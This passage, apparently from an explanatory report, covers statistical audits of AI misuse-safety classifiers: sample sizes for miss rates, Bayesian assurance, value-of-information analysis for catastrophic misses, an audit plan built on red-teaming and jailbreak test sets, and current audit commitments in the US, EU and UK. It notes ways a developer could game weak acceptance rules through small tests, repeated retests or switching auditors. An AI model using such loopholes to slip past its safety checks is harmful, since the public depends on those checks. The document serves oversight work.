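All three tests protect the public about equally well against a classifier whose miss rate is right at the limit. The extra cases in the larger tests mostly benefit the developer of a good classifier, which is a reason to let developers pay for a larger test. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.75% would need roughly 9,000 cases for an 80% chance of passing, so improving the classifier would often help a developer more than enlarging the test.

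Other rules that sound similar are much weaker. If the auditor passes any classifier whose *observed* miss rate is no more than 1%, one that truly misses 1.5% will pass a 100-case test 56% of the time. A rule that passes a classifier unless the test proves it is over the limit is weaker still, and it gives developers a reason to prefer small tests. With 20 cases, the auditor would need two misses to prove that, so a classifier that misses 5% of harmful cases would pass 74% of the time.

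The auditor also has to limit retests. If a developer can ask for a fresh 299-case test after each failure, a classifier with a 1% miss rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Hiring a second auditor after the first reports a failure has the same effect, unless both results are published.

### Uncertain inputs and assurance

Every sample size so far depends on a guess about how well the classifier performs. Riley and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with other plausible values and favour the larger sample size. In their example of a model that predicts back pain partly from brain imaging, assuming a worse fit raised the requirement from 886 patients to 905.

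Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace the single guess with a probability distribution, called a prior, that describes what earlier studies suggest about the model's performance. Their method then works by simulation:

1. Draw one possible set of true values from the prior.
2. Simulate a study of a given size on a population with those values, and record the width of each confidence interval.
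3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Find the smallest study that meets the target.

Planners can choose a sample size to achieve a particular average interval width, which is the conventional target, or to achieve "assurance", such as a 90% chance that the interval will be no wider than they want. The clinical guidance recommends assurance for planners who would lose more from an interval that is too wide than they would gain from an unusually narrow one.

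Their example is the COVID-19 deterioration model again, with slightly different inputs. The conventional method required 1,056 patients for the calibration slope. The Bayesian method required 1,064 to reach the same interval width on average, and 1,181 to reach it with 90% assurance. The difference is small because data on about 70,000 patients had already given a precise estimate of the slope. An auditor usually knows far less about a safety classifier. If the miss rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 8%, the auditor needs about 680 harmful cases for a 90% chance of an interval no wider than 0.04, compared with 457 if the miss rate is assumed to be exactly 5%.

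The prior also has to describe performance in a new setting rather than the average over earlier ones. Sadatsafavi and colleagues wanted to predict performance in London from results in eight other regions. The published interval for the average gap between observed and predicted risk, pooled over those regions, ran from −0.12 to 0.09. For a single new region, the range was −0.25 to 0.24, because regions differ. An auditor with results from eight attack families likewise needs to predict performance on the next family, and the interval for the average of the first eight is too narrow for that. Their method also assumes that London is like a random draw from the same set of regions, an assumption that fails for a new attack designed to beat the classifier.

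Assurance can also be calculated for an acceptance rule, as the chance of passing averaged over the prior. Suppose the auditor thinks a classifier's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 2%. Averaging the pass probabilities in the table above gives the classifier a 36% chance of passing the 299-case test and a 70% chance of passing the 1,941-case test. No test could raise that much above 75%, because there is a one-in-four chance that the miss rate is 2%, in which case the classifier should fail.

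### The value of a test when a miss could be catastrophic

For net benefit, Sadatsafavi and colleagues base the sample size on whether the study would lead to the right decision, instead of on interval widths. One criterion is "optimality assurance", the probability that the strategy that looks best in the sample is the best. For the COVID-19 model at a threshold of 0.2, 90% optimality assurance requires 306 patients.

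Optimality assurance treats all wrong decisions alike, however much they cost. Value-of-information analysis counts the cost:

value of a study = expected benefit of deciding after the study − expected benefit of the best decision now

The value grows with the size of the study but cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which is the gain from knowing the truth. For the COVID-19 model, going from 522 patients to 1,181 would bring only an 8.8% expected gain in net benefit, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues settle on 522. In principle, a planner could also multiply the value by the number of future decisions, subtract the cost of recruiting patients, and choose the sample size with the largest remainder.

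In that example, a wrong decision leads to a modest number of unnecessary or missed treatments. The analysis gives different results when a miss could be catastrophic. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of being good (a miss rate of 0.25%) and a 10% chance of being bad (a miss rate of 2%). Releasing the system with a good classifier gains 1 unit, releasing it with a bad one loses *V* units, and not releasing it gains nothing. The auditor tests 299 harmful cases and permits as many misses as these gains and losses justify.

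| Cost of a bad release (*V*) | Best decision without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the 299-case test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 100 | Refuse | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | Refuse | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | Refuse | 0.90 | 0 |

Perfect information is never worth more than 0.90, because an auditor can always avoid the catastrophe by refusing approval. The value of the real test rises at first as the loss from a catastrophe grows, then falls to zero. Even if the classifier misses none of the 299 cases, it still has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being bad. When the loss is 10,000, that risk is too high for a gain of 1, so the auditor would refuse whatever the result, and running the test would waste money.

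With 1,941 cases, the value at *V* = 10,000 goes back up to almost 0.90, provided the cases are independent and represent real attacks. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a bad classifier would pass anyway because the test set lacks the attacks it misses. Then even with unlimited cases, there is about 1 chance in 900 that a classifier that passes is bad, and the test is worthless once *V* is above 900.

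When the stakes are very high, extra money should usually go to a different kind of evidence, such as tests by outside red-teamers using new methods, or to a second safeguard that reduces the harm from a miss.

The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. Nobody agrees on *V* for help with a biological weapon, and if the prior chance of a bad classifier were 1% instead of 10%, the cutoff would be 9,900 instead of 900. An acceptance rule can be written without stating these numbers, but whoever sets the limit is still making a judgement about them.

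### An audit plan for the running example

The plan below combines the sample sizes from earlier sections with an acceptance rule for the miss rate. The 10% limit is an assumption, and a real audit for weapons-related misuse might require a much lower one.

| Quantity | Target | Cases needed | Source of cases | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, all traffic | Within 20% of its value | 192,000 conversations | Random production traffic | Future traffic will be similar |
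| False positive rate, chemistry | Within 20% of its value, if about 3.4% | 2,700 harmless conversations | Traffic sorted by topic | The sorting finds the difficult questions |
| PPV | Interval 0.1 wide | 206 flags, from about 347,000 conversations | Random production traffic | Reviewers can recognize harm from the transcript |
| Miss rate for plain requests, known jailbreaks and multi-turn requests | Upper bound under 10% for each | 263 of each kind, with up to 18 misses | Investigators' cases, past attacks, synthetic cases | The cases resemble real misuse |
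| Harm let through | A range | None (miss rate × prevalence) | Calculation | The range includes the true prevalence |
| Share of red-teamers who break it within 40 hours | Interval 0.1 wide, if about 10% | 138 people | Paid red-teamers who work all 40 hours | Real attackers are no more skilled |

One sample can serve two rows. The 347,000 conversations needed for PPV would also estimate the overall false positive rate to within about 15%.

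The miss-rate row requires 263 cases of each kind because the classifier has to pass three tests, one for each kind. For a single test, 179 cases with up to 11 misses allowed would give a classifier with a 5% miss rate an 81% chance of passing. Its chance of passing all three would be about 54% with 179 cases of each kind, and 80% with 263. Requiring a pass on every kind stops easy cases from making up for hard ones. If the classifier caught only 70% of multi-turn requests, it would miss about 79 of the 263 and clearly fail.

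The 263 cases have to be independent. If each request has ten variants, as in the earlier clustering example, each kind needs about 500 cases from 50 different requests, and the number of permitted misses also has to allow for clustering.

The three sets contain 789 cases in total, enough for the previous section's paired comparison of an old and an updated classifier, which required 785.

The red-teaming in the last row accounts for most of the work. It takes up to 5,500 hours, far more than labelling the flags. It is also the only row that covers attackers who adapt, so an auditor with a smaller budget would do better to accept a wider interval there than to drop it.

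### What audit regimes require

In the United States, the main commitment to outside audits is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism.

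According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company later committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

None of these accounts mentions a sample size, a precision or a maximum error rate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the objection is sound, and it applies to test sets too. An auditor who tried 30 harmful cases and found no misses could report that the classifier caught every one, even though the upper bound on its miss rate would be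 9.5%.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, goes into more detail. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess under the code. The classifiers discussed here mainly target two of them, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

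Those evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. That would help with a problem in the published red-teaming results, because an auditor could see how many replies would have been harmful without the classifier.

The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Under its glossary, developers can show that an evaluation is valid by using "large enough sample sizes" and by measuring statistical significance and power. This comes close to a statistical standard, but the glossary offers these methods only as examples and gives no number for any of them. The code also leaves developers to set the criteria for an acceptable risk in their own frameworks. A developer could include "an upper bound on the miss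 rate under 1%", which an outside evaluator could then check.

Britain's official guidance concerns method. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The institute's summaries of both give no sample size or precision. A safety case could include either, because a developer who argues that safeguards make misuse unlikely has to say how unlikely, and on what evidence.

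For now, auditors and the companies that hire them have to make this choice. The internal standards due on 31 January would be a natural place to specify a maximum miss rate, a confidence level and the number of retakes allowed, before anyone has results to defend.
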